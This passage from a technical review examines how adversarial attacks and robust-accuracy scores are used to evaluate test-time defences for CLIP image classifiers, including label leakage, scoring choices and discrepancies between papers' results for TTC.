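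Papers on CLIP defences use the name "CW" for at least two attacks. Kim and Um ran the smallest-perturbation version with $c=3$, $\kappa=0$ and 500 steps. They call it $L_2$-bounded but give no bound. The attack reduced undefended CLIP's accuracy to 0.1%, so it passes the usual check on the undefended model. With TTC, accuracy was 42.3% under this attack and 6.8% under PGD-100. Of the four defences Kim and Um tested, TTC ranked second under CW but last under PGD, by 19 points.

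Xing and colleagues ran an attack with ten steps and a fixed budget of 1/255. It appears to be PGD with the C&W loss in place of cross-entropy. That loss is the highest score among the wrong classes minus the true class's score. It doesn't penalise the size of the perturbation, so the attack can continue past the decision boundary. TTC's accuracy was 38.17% under this attack and 39.17% under PGD-10 at the same budget.

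In Xing and colleagues' test, changing the loss from cross-entropy to the C&W margin made little difference to TTC. The big jump in Kim and Um's test probably comes from the attack stopping at the decision boundary. A paper that reports "CW" should give $\kappa$ and state whether the attack had a fixed budget.

### Attacks built to transfer

Some attackers can't inspect the model they want to fool, so they craft images against their own model and hope the images also fool the target. These transfer attacks aim for perturbations that don't depend on the fine details of one network, which is also useful against an unknown defence.

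Ordinary iterative attacks may overfit the undefended model, and *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (2018) suggests resizing, padding or compressing the image to exploit this. *Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization* (2017) reports a test of a very small change, padding images from 330 × 330 to 331 × 331 pixels, which allows only four positions, one pixel apart. Even so, images from iterative attacks transferred much less well between positions than images from single-step attacks did.

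DI²-FGSM tries to prevent this by showing the network a slightly different version of the image at each step. With a set probability, it shrinks the image by a random amount and pads it back to full size at a random position before computing the gradient:

$$x^{(k+1)}=\Pi\Big(x^{(k)}+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_x L\big(h(T_k(x^{(k)})),y\big)\Big)$$

Here $T_k$ is the random transformation at step $k$. The attacker uses it only to compute the gradient and submits the image without shrinking or padding. Over many steps, the updates build up changes that work at most positions and add little to those that work at only one. Each step still needs one gradient computation, so the attack takes about as much compute as PGD. *RobustBlack* (Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) describes related methods that add momentum to the updates or shift the image instead of resizing it.

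Kim and Um ran DI²-FGSM with the same budget, step size and number of steps as PGD-100, so the main difference between the two is the random transformations. They applied the transformation with a probability of 0.5 and a resize rate of 0.9, which normally means shrinking the image to no less than 90% of its width. The table gives average accuracy over ten datasets for CLIP ViT-B/32, with a budget of 4/255 for PGD, DI²-FGSM and AutoAttack. MTA is a defence that combines the features of up to 127 augmented views of each image.

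| Defence | PGD-100 | DI²-FGSM | C&W, κ = 0 | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| MAC | 45.2% | 21.3% | 47.5% | 47.4% |
| R-TPT | 37.5% | 20.8% | 41.4% | 43.4% |
| MTA | 25.8% | 14.5% | 31.7% | 32.5% |
| TTC | 6.8% | 5.1% | 42.3% | 8.4% |

DI²-FGSM was the strongest attack in the table against each of the four defences. It cut MAC's lead over R-TPT from 7.7 points to 0.5 and more than halved MAC's accuracy, to 21.3%. That is only 3.8 points above MAC's accuracy against an attack that Kim and Um designed specifically to defeat it. An attacker who did not know of MAC could therefore do most of the damage that this tailored attack did.

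MAC may have lost so much because much of its success against PGD depends on geometric changes to the image, and DI²-FGSM trains the perturbation to survive changes of that kind. MAC creates its second view of the image with a small random rotation, shift and change of scale, then applies other changes such as blur. When Kim and Um removed the geometric changes, MAC's accuracy under PGD-100 fell from 45.2% to 6.0%.

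A second possible reason is that MAC may underestimate the damage from a perturbation that survives resizing. MAC also uses random augmentations to estimate how badly an attack has damaged the image, and it weakens its counterattack when the features barely move. The published accuracies cannot separate the two effects, but measuring the strength of the counterattack on PGD and DI²-FGSM images would help.

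### Targeted and label-free objectives

An attacker can also keep PGD and change what it optimises. Nie and colleagues did this at 4/255 with 50 steps to test their own defence, contrastive spectral rectification (CSR). CSR blurs a copy of the image and compares the copy's features with the original's. If their cosine similarity is below 0.85, CSR treats the image as attacked and optimises a small perturbation that moves the image's features towards those of the blurred copy and away from their starting point.

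They used three objectives:

- The cross-modal attack minimises the cosine between the image's features and the text vector of the true class. This is close to the usual untargeted attack, but it ignores the wrong classes, whereas cross-entropy pulls the image towards the most likely ones.
- The targeted attack picks one wrong class and raises its probability.
- The label-free attack minimises the cosine between the features of the attacked image and those of the original. It needs neither the true label nor the class names.

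The label-free attack needs a random start. At the original image the cosine is at its maximum of 1, so the gradient is zero and an attack that starts there cannot move.

Nie and colleagues don't name the dataset for this comparison, but all four clean accuracies match their ImageNet results for CLIP ViT-B/16. FARE is an adversarially finetuned version of CLIP, included for reference. APGD is the attack they label "AutoAttack".

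| Attack | Undefended CLIP | FARE | TTC | CSR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean images) | 63.9% | 48.0% | 40.9% | 62.5% |
| Cross-modal, PGD | 0.0% | 46.2% | 2.7% | 60.3% |
| Cross-modal, APGD | 0.0% | 45.9% | 0.3% | 60.1% |
| Targeted, PGD | 0.0% | 46.7% | 25.4% | 46.9% |
| Targeted, PGD with DLR loss | 0.0% | 46.3% | 6.8% | 46.4% |
| Targeted, APGD | 0.0% | 46.3% | 6.2% | 45.0% |
| Label-free, PGD | 0.1% | 46.6% | 10.2% | 49.7% |
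| Label-free, APGD | 0.0% | 46.0% | 1.6% | 47.6% |

The hardest objective differs between defences. CSR did best against the cross-modal attack, and its score fell by 13.4 points when PGD was targeted rather than untargeted. TTC did worst against the cross-modal attack, and its score was nearly ten times as high against targeted PGD. Testing with only one of these objectives would overstate the robustness of one defence or the other.

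Whether CSR beats adversarial finetuning (FARE) on attacked images also depends on the attack's objective. Under the cross-modal attack, CSR leads by about 14 points, but when each defence is judged by its lowest accuracy, CSR scores 45.0% and FARE 45.9%. CSR keeps its large advantage on clean images. FARE's accuracy varied by less than one point across all seven attacks, so a single attack would have measured it well.

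TTC's 25.4% accuracy under targeted PGD probably reflects a weakness in that attack. As the probability of the target class approaches 1, the gradient of cross-entropy vanishes, which may stop the attack before it has moved the features far. The DLR loss avoids this problem and reduced TTC's accuracy to 6.8%. Changing the loss made almost no difference for CSR, so vanishing gradients cannot explain its results.

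### What AutoAttack adds

Many papers include AutoAttack as their strongest test. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, ran it on more than 50 classifiers and found that 13 of them had robust accuracy over ten percentage points below the published figures. They attacked the same models they scored, whereas an oblivious test runs AutoAttack on the undefended model and then scores the defended one on the resulting inputs.

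AutoAttack stops attacking an image once one of its attacks fools the undefended model, even if the defence would easily repair that image. If the first attack, untargeted APGD, fools CLIP on every image, the other three never run, and the AutoAttack result measures robustness to untargeted APGD alone.

AutoAttack also returns unaltered copies of the images that the model already got wrong. Undefended CLIP had an average clean accuracy of 58.9% in Kim and Um's test, so about 41% of the images in a full AutoAttack output would be unaltered. Ordinary PGD code alters every image. A comparison between PGD and AutoAttack can therefore involve different sets of attacked images as well as different attacks.

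In Kim and Um's results, all four defences did better against AutoAttack than against PGD-100, by between 1.6 and 6.7 points. If an evaluation already includes PGD-100, adding AutoAttack in this form does not make it stricter. Nie and colleagues, however, found that APGD was a stronger attack than PGD at the same budget and number of steps. On general object datasets, switching from PGD to APGD lowered CSR's accuracy from 78.0% to 66.4% and R-TPT's from 36.2% to 28.4%.

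The settings may explain some of this disagreement. Croce and Hein specify 100 steps for each run of APGD, but the version in Torchattacks takes 10 steps by default. Kim and Um used the default settings of a library that they do not name, so their APGD may have taken far fewer steps than their PGD. It is hard to predict how fewer steps would change the score, because several CLIP defences do better against longer attacks. A paper should state the library, the version and the number of steps.

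The experimenter can run each component separately on every image to get the benefit of the whole ensemble. Targeted APGD is the most useful addition, because it changes the objective. FAB looks for the smallest perturbation, so it tends to leave images near the decision boundary, as C&W does with $\kappa=0$. Square Attack tends to do the same, because it normally stops changing an image once it fools the model. Both are valuable for attacking a defended model directly, but much less so for making images that must still fool the model after an unknown correction.

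### A small suite and its score

Four attacks cover most of these differences. All of them use the same $L_\infty$ budget, 100 steps and a random start:

1. PGD with cross-entropy and a step size of $\epsilon/4$.
2. The same attack with the random resizing and padding of DI²-FGSM.
3. Targeted APGD with the DLR loss, run separately towards each of the three highest-scoring wrong classes.
4. Label-free PGD.

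On a two-class dataset such as PCAM, the plain difference between the two scores can replace the DLR loss. The suite takes about 600 gradient computations per image, six times as many as PGD-100 alone, but the saved images can be reused for every defence of the same model. C&W is worth adding with several values of $\kappa$ and reporting separately, since it doesn't keep to the common budget.

The experimenter should record the undefended model's accuracy under each attack, then run the defence on all six sets of attacked images and on the clean images. As with step counts and budgets, the score is the per-image worst case, so an image counts as correct only if the defence classifies all seven versions correctly. The experimenter should take this worst case over the defended predictions, because AutoAttack's own worst case, computed on the undefended model, would discard most of the images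 before the defence was run on them.

CSR's lowest average in the comparison of objectives was 45.0%, but its worst-case score would be lower if targeted and label-free attacks broke different images. Papers should therefore publish the worst-case score alongside each attack's result. Random defences again need a control for chance errors, which here means running the defence seven times on the images from a single attack.

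The attacker in this test still knows nothing about the defence. Evaluators must fix the suite and its settings before anyone sees the defended results, because choosing $\kappa$ or the resize rate to suit a particular defence would use knowledge that an oblivious attacker does not have.

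## Choosing which images to attack and computing robust accuracy

CLIP misclassifies about a third of test images before anyone attacks them. The experimenter has to decide whether to attack those images too, and whether to count one as a success if CLIP classifies it correctly once the defence is applied. Papers on CLIP defences differ on this, and on some datasets the choice changes the reported robust accuracy by more than 50 percentage points.

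### Three scores from one experiment

Let $C$ be the set of clean test images that the undefended model classifies correctly. As before, $x_i$ is a clean image, $x'_i$ its attacked version, $y_i$ its true label and $\hat h$ the defended classifier.

The attack-all score comes from attacking every image and counting the correct answers:

$$S_{\text{all}}=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf 1\big[\hat h(x'_i)=y_i\big]$$

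For the selective score, the experimenter attacks only the images in $C$. The others go through the defence unaltered, and all $N$ images count:

$$S_{\text{sel}}=\frac1N\Big(\sum_{i\in C}\mathbf 1\big[\hat h(x'_i)=y_i\big]+\sum_{i\notin C}\mathbf 1\big[\hat h(x_i)=y_i\big]\Big)$$

The retention rate leaves out the images that the undefended model got wrong:

$$S_{\text{ret}}=\frac1{|C|}\sum_{i\in C}\mathbf 1\big[\hat h(x'_i)=y_i\big]$$

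Suppose a test set has 1,000 images and the undefended model gets 665 right. After the attack and the defence, 500 of those 665 are still right. Of the other 335, 60 become right if the experimenter attacks them before applying the defence, but only 5 do if the experimenter does not attack them.

| Score | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Attack-all | (500 + 60) / 1,000 | 56.0% |
| Selective | (500 + 5) / 1,000 | 50.5% |
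| Retention rate | 500 / 665 | 75.2% |

A paper could report any of the three as "robust accuracy". A fourth version counts the 335 images as wrong whatever the defence does with them, which gives 50.0%.

The retention rate is the easiest to misread, because its denominator depends on the model. A model with 40% clean accuracy that keeps 90% of its correct answers under attack classifies 36% of all images correctly. A model with 70% clean accuracy that keeps 60% classifies 42% correctly, despite its lower retention rate. The retention rate can therefore be used to compare defences of one model on one set of images, but not to compare CLIP with an adversarially finetuned version.

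### How an attack can reveal the label

An attack could turn 60 wrong answers into right ones because PGD uses the true label to compute its gradient, even for an image that the model already misclassifies. The perturbation points away from the true class, so a defence that reverses it moves the image towards that class. Malik and colleagues call the resulting gains label leakage.

The two-pixel classifier from earlier, whose score is $3a-2b-0.42$, illustrates this. Suppose the defence moves both pixels towards their average and slightly past it, as feature correction does with $\alpha=1.2$. The clean image is (0.4, 0.4), and the attacker may change each pixel by 0.1. The table shows what happens when the correct answer is a positive score and when it is a negative one.

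| Correct answer | Clean image | After the attack | After the correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | (0.4, 0.4) scores −0.02: wrong | (0.3, 0.5) scores −0.52: wrong | (0.42, 0.38) scores 0.08: right |
| Negative | (0.4, 0.4) scores −0.02: right | (0.5, 0.3) scores 0.48: wrong | (0.38, 0.42) scores −0.12: right |

The defended classifier is right in both cases, although the clean picture is the same and the correct answers are opposite, so it must have got the answer from the direction of the attack. Without an attack, the two pixels already equal their average, so the correction does nothing and the score stays at −0.02. With $\alpha=1$, the correction would also return the attacked image's score to −0.02, so in this example the answer leaks only if the correction overshoots.

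To measure the effect, Malik and colleagues attacked all 142,606 images in their 12 datasets and applied feature correction with a range of noise strengths and values of $\alpha$. They then counted the images that CLIP had originally misclassified but that were classified correctly after correction. The count was zero at $\alpha=0$ and grew with $\alpha$, peaking at about two thirds of the images that CLIP had misclassified.

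Leakage on this scale produced accuracies too high to be measures of robustness. With $\alpha=2.4$, the attack-all score reached 85.3% against the largest budget, while CLIP's clean accuracy was 66.5%. The last column of the table shows how much leakage added to Defend-CLIP's score at its published settings.

| Budget | Highest attack-all score with α = 2.4 | Leakage at Defend-CLIP's published settings |
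|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 73.5% | 3.7 points |
| 4/255 | 81.9% | 4.5 points |
| 8/255 | 80.6% | 2.3 points |
| 16/255 | 85.3% | 0.5 points |

The best evidence for the explanation is a control without an attack. Malik and colleagues applied the correction to the same misclassified images without attacking them, and CLIP classified almost none of them correctly, compared with tens of thousands when the images were attacked first. The correction alone therefore doesn't fix CLIP's ordinary mistakes.

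Leakage can also distort the design of a defence. In these experiments, the attack-all score kept rising with $\alpha$, so anyone who tuned $\alpha$ by that score would have chosen the largest value available. Rescoring the finished defence would not undo that choice.

### Leakage in ATAC

Su and Balogh (2025) found the same effect with a different defence, *ATAC*. ATAC makes five altered copies of the image, one flipped horizontally and four rotated, and compares their features with those of the original. If the differences point in similar directions, it treats the image as attacked and shifts its features a long way along the average difference.

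ATAC averaged 80.94% accuracy over 13 datasets under PGD-10 at 4/255. On clean images it averaged 60.20%, and undefended CLIP averaged 62.57%. At most 62.57 points of ATAC's score under attack can come from images that CLIP originally got right, so at least 18.37 must be leakage from images that CLIP got wrong. The most extreme case is Country211, in which the task is to name the country where a photograph was taken. CLIP is right on 15.25% of the clean images and ATAC on 65.55% of the attacked ones, so at least 50 points of ATAC's score there are leakage.

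Su and Balogh suspected that the attack was giving away the label, and they tested this on six datasets by varying how much the attack depended on it:

| Attack | Undefended CLIP | ATAC |
|---|---|---|
| PGD at 4/255 | 0.03% | 81.36% |
| PGD at 127.5/255 | 0.00% | 88.74% |
| PGD at 4/255, stopped once CLIP is wrong | 0.03% | 54.13% |
| Label-free PGD | 10.04% | 37.51% |
| Targeted PGD | 0.21% | 35.44% |

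The second row can't measure robustness, because its budget also lets an attacker replace the image with a plain grey square. The other rows support the explanation but don't isolate the effect of leakage. A targeted attack may also make images that CLIP originally classified correctly harder to restore. Stopping the attack early may also leave too faint a trace to open ATAC's gate. Running the defence with the gate always open, and scoring the two groups of images separately, would show how much each cause contributed.

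Early stopping should also leave images that CLIP already misclassifies almost unchanged, because they meet the stopping condition at once. This brings the result close to a selective score. Su and Balogh's statement that attacked accuracy then no longer exceeds clean accuracy holds for the average but not for every dataset. On DTD, a dataset of textures, ATAC still scored higher under the early-stopped attack (49.73%) than on clean images (38.46%).

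ATAC's results under AutoAttack offer a further check, because AutoAttack leaves already misclassified images unaltered and so gives something close to a selective score. On the same six datasets at 4/255, ATAC averaged 78.57% under a C&W attack and 60.23% under AutoAttack, while CLIP averaged 60.76% on clean images. On every dataset, ATAC's accuracy under AutoAttack was within three points of CLIP's clean accuracy. For aircraft models, ATAC scored 54.10% under C&W and 17.52% under AutoAttack, and CLIP scored 20.16% on clean images. Most of the gap between the two attacks probably comes from which images each one altered, not from AutoAttack being much stronger.

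### Does selective scoring solve the problem?

Malik and colleagues recommend the selective approach and used it to test every defence in their comparison. It suits the oblivious threat model, because an attacker who sees that CLIP already misclassifies an image has no reason to alter it. It also removes the leakage described above. They also say that a defended model cannot be more accurate under attack than the undefended model is on clean images, and they treat CLIP's clean accuracy of 66.5% as the upper limit.

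That ceiling is wrong because some defences make CLIP more accurate on clean images. In Malik and colleagues' own results, a transformation ensemble called TTE reaches 66.98% clean accuracy. The gain can be much larger on a single dataset. Xing and colleagues found that adding random noise to the satellite images in EuroSAT raised CLIP's accuracy from 42.59% to 53.24%. Nobody had attacked those images, so the noise cannot have revealed any labels.

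Robust accuracy should not exceed the defended model's own clean accuracy, where the running minimum starts. Brahma and Biswas report that Defend-CLIP scored 37.86% on EuroSAT images attacked at 4/255. That score is below undefended CLIP's clean accuracy, so it would pass the check that Malik and colleagues propose. But Defend-CLIP scored only 31.11% on clean EuroSAT images, so the attack raised its accuracy.

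Selective scoring does not prevent this. AOM's clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 55.10%, but its selective score at 4/255 was 74.26% under PGD-10 and 83.38% under PGD-100. CLIP alone classifies about 85% of these images correctly, but AOM's correction makes it misclassify many of them when they are clean. An attacker could therefore beat AOM on those images by leaving them unchanged, yet they count as robust in the selective score.

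The opposite problem arises with images that only the defended model classifies correctly. The selective approach does not attack them, because the undefended model misclassifies them, so they count as correct without being tested against an attack. The invented example has five such images. For a defence with 53% clean accuracy on EuroSAT, they must make up at least 10% of the dataset.

Malik and colleagues state that they passed misclassified images through the defence unaltered, but it is unclear whether they counted these images. On clean EuroSAT images, DOC's accuracy is 53.11% and CLIP's is 42.59%, so there are at least 10.5% of images that DOC classifies correctly and CLIP does not. Passing those images through unaltered should keep DOC's score at 10.5% or more, apart from small random changes, but its score at 16/255 is 2.32%. Either the misclassified images counted as wrong, as they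 do in some of the paper's graphs, or DOC ran with different settings on clean and attacked images.

A stricter score avoids all of these problems. The experimenter attacks every image, and counts one as robust only if the defended model is right both with and without the attack:

$$S_{\text{both}}=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf 1\big[\hat h(x_i)=y_i\big]\;\mathbf 1\big[\hat h(x'_i)=y_i\big]$$

This score is the worst case for each image over two perturbation budgets, one of them zero, so it cannot exceed the defended model's clean accuracy. Leakage does not raise it, because an image classified correctly only when attacked does not count. In the invented example, suppose the defence causes 20 of the 500 surviving images to be misclassified when they are clean, and 3 of the 5 clean images it corrects also survive an attack. The score is then (480 + 3) / 1,000, or 48.3%. For AOM on CIFAR-10,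 it could be no higher than 55.10%.

Attacking all the images takes more computation than attacking only those that CLIP classifies correctly, about 50% more if CLIP's clean accuracy is two thirds. But it lets the experimenter calculate every score in this section from the same run.

### Random defences

Many test-time defences add noise or choose random crops, so the same attacked image can come out right on one run and wrong on the next. The attack usually has a random start as well. Xing and colleagues therefore ran each defence three times and reported the mean and standard deviation over 16 datasets:

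| Defence | 1/255 | 4/255 |
|---|---|---|
| TTC | 39.17% ± 0.02 | 20.63% ± 0.05 |
| TTE | 33.28% ± 3.98 | 7.79% ± 3.23 |

TTE classifies nine views of each image, made by flipping and cropping it, and combines the results. Its accuracy varies widely between runs, so three runs are too few to estimate its average precisely. A 95% confidence interval for the mean of three runs extends about 2.5 standard deviations either way, or from about 23% to 43% for TTE at 1/255. TTC's average lies inside that range, so these runs alone don't establish that TTC is better at 1/255, though it is clearly ahead at 4/255.

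Averaging over the 16 datasets barely reduced this variation. At 1/255, the standard deviation of TTE's average was 3.98 points, almost the same as the typical 3.99 on a single dataset. It would have been about 1.1 if the results had varied independently across datasets. TTE's accuracy must therefore have risen and fallen on all the datasets together, perhaps because each run used the same set of crops throughout. In that case, adding datasets would not reduce the variation, so more runs would be needed.

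Randomness in the defence is worth measuring separately from randomness in the attack. To do this, the experimenter can run the defence several times on one saved set of attacked images, then repeat the attack with new random starts. If most of the variation comes from the attack, combining the restarts into a single stronger attack is better than averaging over them.

An average over runs also doesn't show that an attacker can succeed by uploading the same file repeatedly. If a defence classifies an attacked image correctly 90% of the time, with independent errors, its probability of classifying it correctly in all ten of ten attempts is only $0.9^{10}$, or 35%.

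Two defences that both average 90% accuracy over single runs can differ greatly against an attacker with ten attempts. The accuracy of a defence that is right 90% of the time on every image falls to 35%, while that of a defence that is always right on 90% of the images and always wrong on the rest stays at 90%.

To tell them apart, the experimenter runs the defence $n$ times on each attacked image and records how often it is right. If it is right $r$ times, an unbiased estimate of the chance of surviving $k$ attempts, for $k\le n$, is

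$$\binom{r}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

and the average of this over all images is the accuracy against $k$ attempts. For an image that comes out right in 18 of 20 runs, the estimate for ten attempts is 24%. Simply raising 18/20 to the tenth power gives 35%, which is too high on average, because random errors in the estimated success rate don't cancel out when one raises it to a power.

### How many images to test

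Attacks and defences take time to run, so many experiments use only a sample of each test set. Su and Balogh used 2,000 images per dataset to choose ATAC's settings and up to 4,000 to study leakage. Malik and colleagues took five images per class from ImageNet and four variants of it, which gave 5,000 images for the larger sets and about 1,000 for the smaller ones.

If a defence is right on a share $p$ of $n$ randomly chosen images, an approximate 95% confidence interval for its accuracy on the whole population is

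$$p\pm1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

The interval for the selective score of 50.5% on 1,000 images runs from 47.4% to 53.6%. For accuracies near 50%, the margin is about 10 percentage points with 100 images, 3 with 1,000 and 1 with 10,000. A Wilson interval is more reliable for very small samples or accuracies very close to 0% or 100%.

Some published comparisons rest on differences smaller than a single image. On ImageNet-A, a collection of photographs that classifiers often misclassify, Malik and colleagues report robust accuracy of 15.98% for ReACT-CLIP and 15.97% for SS-TPT at 1/255, and mark ReACT-CLIP as the winner. With about 1,000 images, each image accounts for 0.1 percentage points, so the two defences classified the same number correctly and the difference is due to rounding.

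Comparisons between defences can be more precise than the separate intervals suggest, provided that both defences ran on the same images. Only the images on which they disagree affect the difference. If the first defence alone is right on $b$ images and the second alone on $c$, the difference is $(b-c)/n$ and its standard error is about

$$\frac1n\sqrt{b+c-\frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}$$

Suppose that one defence scores 50.5% on 1,000 images and another scores 48.0%. They disagree on 65 images, of which the first classifies 45 correctly and the second 20. The first defence leads by 2.5 points, with a margin of error of 1.6, so the lead is probably real. Treating the two results as independent would increase the margin of error to 4.4 points, too large to tell which defence is better.

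These intervals cover only the choice of images. The standard deviation over repeated runs covers only the randomness of the attack and defence, so TTC's ± 0.02 does not mean its accuracy on a new sample of images would be within 0.02 points of 39.17%. Neither accounts for the possibility that a better attack exists.

### Averaging over datasets

CLIP papers usually calculate accuracy on each dataset and then average these accuracies, giving every dataset equal weight. In the results of Malik and colleagues, DTD has 1,880 test images and Caltech256 has 30,607, so one DTD image affects the average as much as 16 Caltech256 images. Pooling all the images would weight them equally, but Caltech256, EuroSAT and Food101 would then make up 58% of the total.

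Whether accuracy is averaged over datasets or over images can change which of two defences ranks higher. SS-TPT has an average clean accuracy of 63.27% over the 12 datasets, and TTC has 62.57%. Weighting by the number of images gives 64.5% for SS-TPT and 68.5% for TTC. Most of the change comes from EuroSAT, which has 19% of the images. TTC scores 53.13% on that dataset, and SS-TPT scores 17.31%.

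A plain average is reasonable if each dataset stands for a different kind of task, but it makes leakage worse. Leakage can be greatest on datasets where CLIP is often wrong, and some of those are small but count as much as the large ones. A paper should therefore always report the result for each dataset next to the average.

The average retention rate across datasets depends on how it is calculated. Suppose CLIP has a clean accuracy of 90% on one dataset and 20% on another, and a defence scores 81% and 8% under attack, with no credit for images that CLIP got wrong. The retention rates are 90% and 40%, which average 65%. Dividing the average robust accuracy by the average clean accuracy instead gives 81%. Both calculations are legitimate, so the paper must state which one it used.

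### What to record and report

A record for each image is more useful than a set of totals. It should show whether the undefended model classified the clean and attacked versions correctly, and how many times the defended model was right on each version. With this record, anyone can calculate all the scores above, compare two defences image by image, and estimate how either would perform against repeated attempts.

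A paper should report every robust accuracy beside the clean accuracy of the same defence, measured on the same images with the same settings. For example, under PGD-100 at 4/255, AOM's robust accuracy is within three points of ReACT-CLIP's, but its clean accuracy on the same nine datasets is almost 13 points lower.

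## Why papers report different figures for the same defence

Most recent papers on CLIP defences use TTC, the counterattack that Xing and colleagues proposed in 2025, as a baseline, but they report very different robust accuracies for it. On ImageNet at a budget of 4/255, the original paper reports 12.68%, Kim and Um report 4.7%, and Nie and colleagues report 2.7%. Averages over several datasets at the same budget range from 6.8% to 31.33%.

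### TTC in four papers

The table gives the settings behind each figure. "Inferred" marks settings that the paper doesn't state but its results imply.

| Paper | Datasets | CLIP version | Budget | Attack steps | Attack step size | Counterattack steps | Images attacked | Robust | Clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xing and colleagues | ImageNet | ViT-B/32 (inferred) | 4/255 | 10 | Not given | 5 | All (inferred) | 12.68% | 34.00% |
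| Kim and Um | ImageNet | ViT-B/32 | 4/255 | 100 | 1/255 | 2 (inferred) | Not stated | 4.7% | 51.8% |
| Nie and colleagues | ImageNet (inferred) | ViT-B/16 | 4/255 | 50 | Not given | Unclear | All (inferred) | 2.7% | 40.9% |
| Xing and colleagues | 16 | ViT-B/32 (inferred) | 4/255 | 10 | Not given | 5 | All (inferred) | 20.63% | 55.99% |
| Kim and Um | 10 | ViT-B/32 | 4/255 | 100 | 1/255 | 2 (inferred) | Not stated | 6.8% | 56.6% |
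| Nie and colleagues | 16 | ViT-B/16 | 4/255 | 50 | Not given | Unclear | All (inferred) | 8.5% | 55.0% |
| Malik and colleagues | 12 | ViT-B/32 | 4/255 | 10 | Not given | 5 (inferred) | Those CLIP gets right | 23.31% | 62.57% |
| Malik and colleagues | 9 | ViT-B/32 | 4/255 | 100 | Not given | 5 (inferred) | Those CLIP gets right | 31.33% | 60.12% |
| Xing and colleagues | 16 | ViT-B/32 (inferred) | 1/255 | 10 | Not given | 2 | All (inferred) | 39.17% | 59.75% |
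| Nie and colleagues | 16 | ViT-B/32 | 1/255 | 10 | Not given | Unclear | All (inferred) | 30.9% | 57.2% |
| Malik and colleagues | 12 | ViT-B/32 | 1/255 | 10 | Not given | 5 (inferred) | Those CLIP gets right | 32.35% | 62.57% |

The CLIP version for the original results comes from Kim and Um, who reprint some of those results under ViT-B/32. The 8.5% is a weighted average of the results Nie and colleagues report for four groups of datasets.

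Other results show which images two of the papers attacked. Xing and colleagues report that adding random noise raises CLIP's clean accuracy on EuroSAT by more than ten points. If they had attacked only the images that CLIP classifies correctly, and included the rest in the score unattacked, noise would have scored at least 10% under attack, but it scored 0.00% at 4/255. Nie and colleagues report that on Country211 their defence, CSR, scores 22.9% under attack and 16.6% on clean images, while undefended CLIP scores 17.0% on clean images. A gain that large under attack almost certainly means that they also attacked images CLIP had misclassified.

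### Clean accuracy as a clue to the defence's settings

TTC's clean accuracy differs greatly on some datasets between its two published settings, which use two and five counterattack steps. On ImageNet, TTC lowers CLIP's clean accuracy by 10.3 points with two steps and by 25.7 points with five.

Kim and Um report a drop of 10.4 points, from 62.2% to 51.8%, which is consistent with two steps. Their drop on OxfordPets is 3.4 points, also close to the original paper's figure for two steps (4.1) and far from its figure for five (22.7). They state that they ran the official code with its default settings, so they apparently tested TTC at 4/255 with the setting its designers had used for 1/255. This is reasonable for a user who doesn't know the attack strength, but it does not reproduce the original experiment at 4/255.

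Malik and colleagues probably ran TTC with five steps even against the weakest attacks, because they report the same clean accuracy for every attack budget and it is close to the original five-step results. On OxfordPets, their clean accuracy is 65.49%, compared with the original 64.70% with five steps and 83.35% with two. Averaged over their 12 datasets, it is 62.57%, compared with the original 62.54% with five steps and 65.47% with two.

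Nie and colleagues' results don't match either setting. On ViT-B/32, TTC lowers clean accuracy by 2.0 points on OxfordPets, which suggests two steps, but by 8.8 points on SUN397, which is closer to the drop originally reported for five steps (11.8) than for two (3.4). The version of CLIP doesn't explain the discrepancy. In Nie and colleagues' results for ViT-B/16, TTC lowers clean accuracy by an average of 11.5 points on nine datasets. Kim and Um ran TTC on the same version of CLIP, on those nine datasets and one more, and the average drop was only 2.2 points. The two groups must have used different settings, code or preprocessing.

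### Checking whether two attacks match

Results on models without a test-time defence help to compare the attacks used in different papers. An adversarially finetuned model is especially useful because its accuracy under attack is usually well above zero, so it responds to small changes in attack strength. If two papers report the same accuracy for the same finetuned model on every dataset, their attacks are probably equivalent, even if neither gives the step size.

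Xing and colleagues and Malik and colleagues both report results for PMG-AFT. At 1/255, the robust accuracies in the two papers are within 0.15 points of each other on all 12 shared datasets. At 4/255, they are within 0.05 points on nine datasets, but the later paper's figures are lower on the other three. Accuracy falls from 10.20% to 1.18% on CIFAR-10, with similar falls on CIFAR-100 and STL10. Something about the attack changed on those three datasets, all of which contain small images that CLIP's preprocessing enlarges.

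Nie and colleagues tested TTC on ViT-B/32 with the same budget (1/255), number of steps and 16 datasets as Xing and colleagues' original test, but TTC averaged 30.9% rather than 39.17%. The attacks or the data must have differed, because undefended CLIP's accuracy under attack was 6.3% on Caltech101 and 24.8% on PCAM, compared with 14.67% and 0.08% in the original. No single correction would reconcile the two sets of results, since TTC did worse than in the original on OxfordPets (30.7% against 57.87%) but better on CIFAR-10 (43.3% against 28.75%).

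Two papers can use the same dataset name for different sets of images, and comparing clean accuracy without a defence helps to check for this. On Caltech101, CLIP ViT-B/32 scores 91.3% in Kim and Um's paper, which used 2,465 test images, and 85.69% in Malik and colleagues', which used 8,677. On EuroSAT, CLIP scores 29.5% on 8,100 images in the first paper and 42.59% on 27,000 in the second.

Papers can agree closely on the same defence. Kim and Um, like Malik and colleagues, tested MAC with PGD-10 at 4/255 on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, STL10 and Caltech256. The two papers' results for MAC differ by at most 0.71 points in robust accuracy and 0.55 points in clean accuracy.

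### Which differences have a known cause

The clearest case is in Malik and colleagues' paper, where the figure rises from 23.31% to 31.33% because the attack changed, not because the second figure covers fewer datasets.

Their 10-step average is also fairly close to the original 20.63%. On the 12 datasets they used, the original results average 21.2%, about two points from theirs. More than half of that gap comes from EuroSAT and CIFAR-100. The scoring could explain the difference on EuroSAT, because they do not attack images that CLIP already misclassifies when clean, and TTC correctly classifies at least 10.5% of those images.

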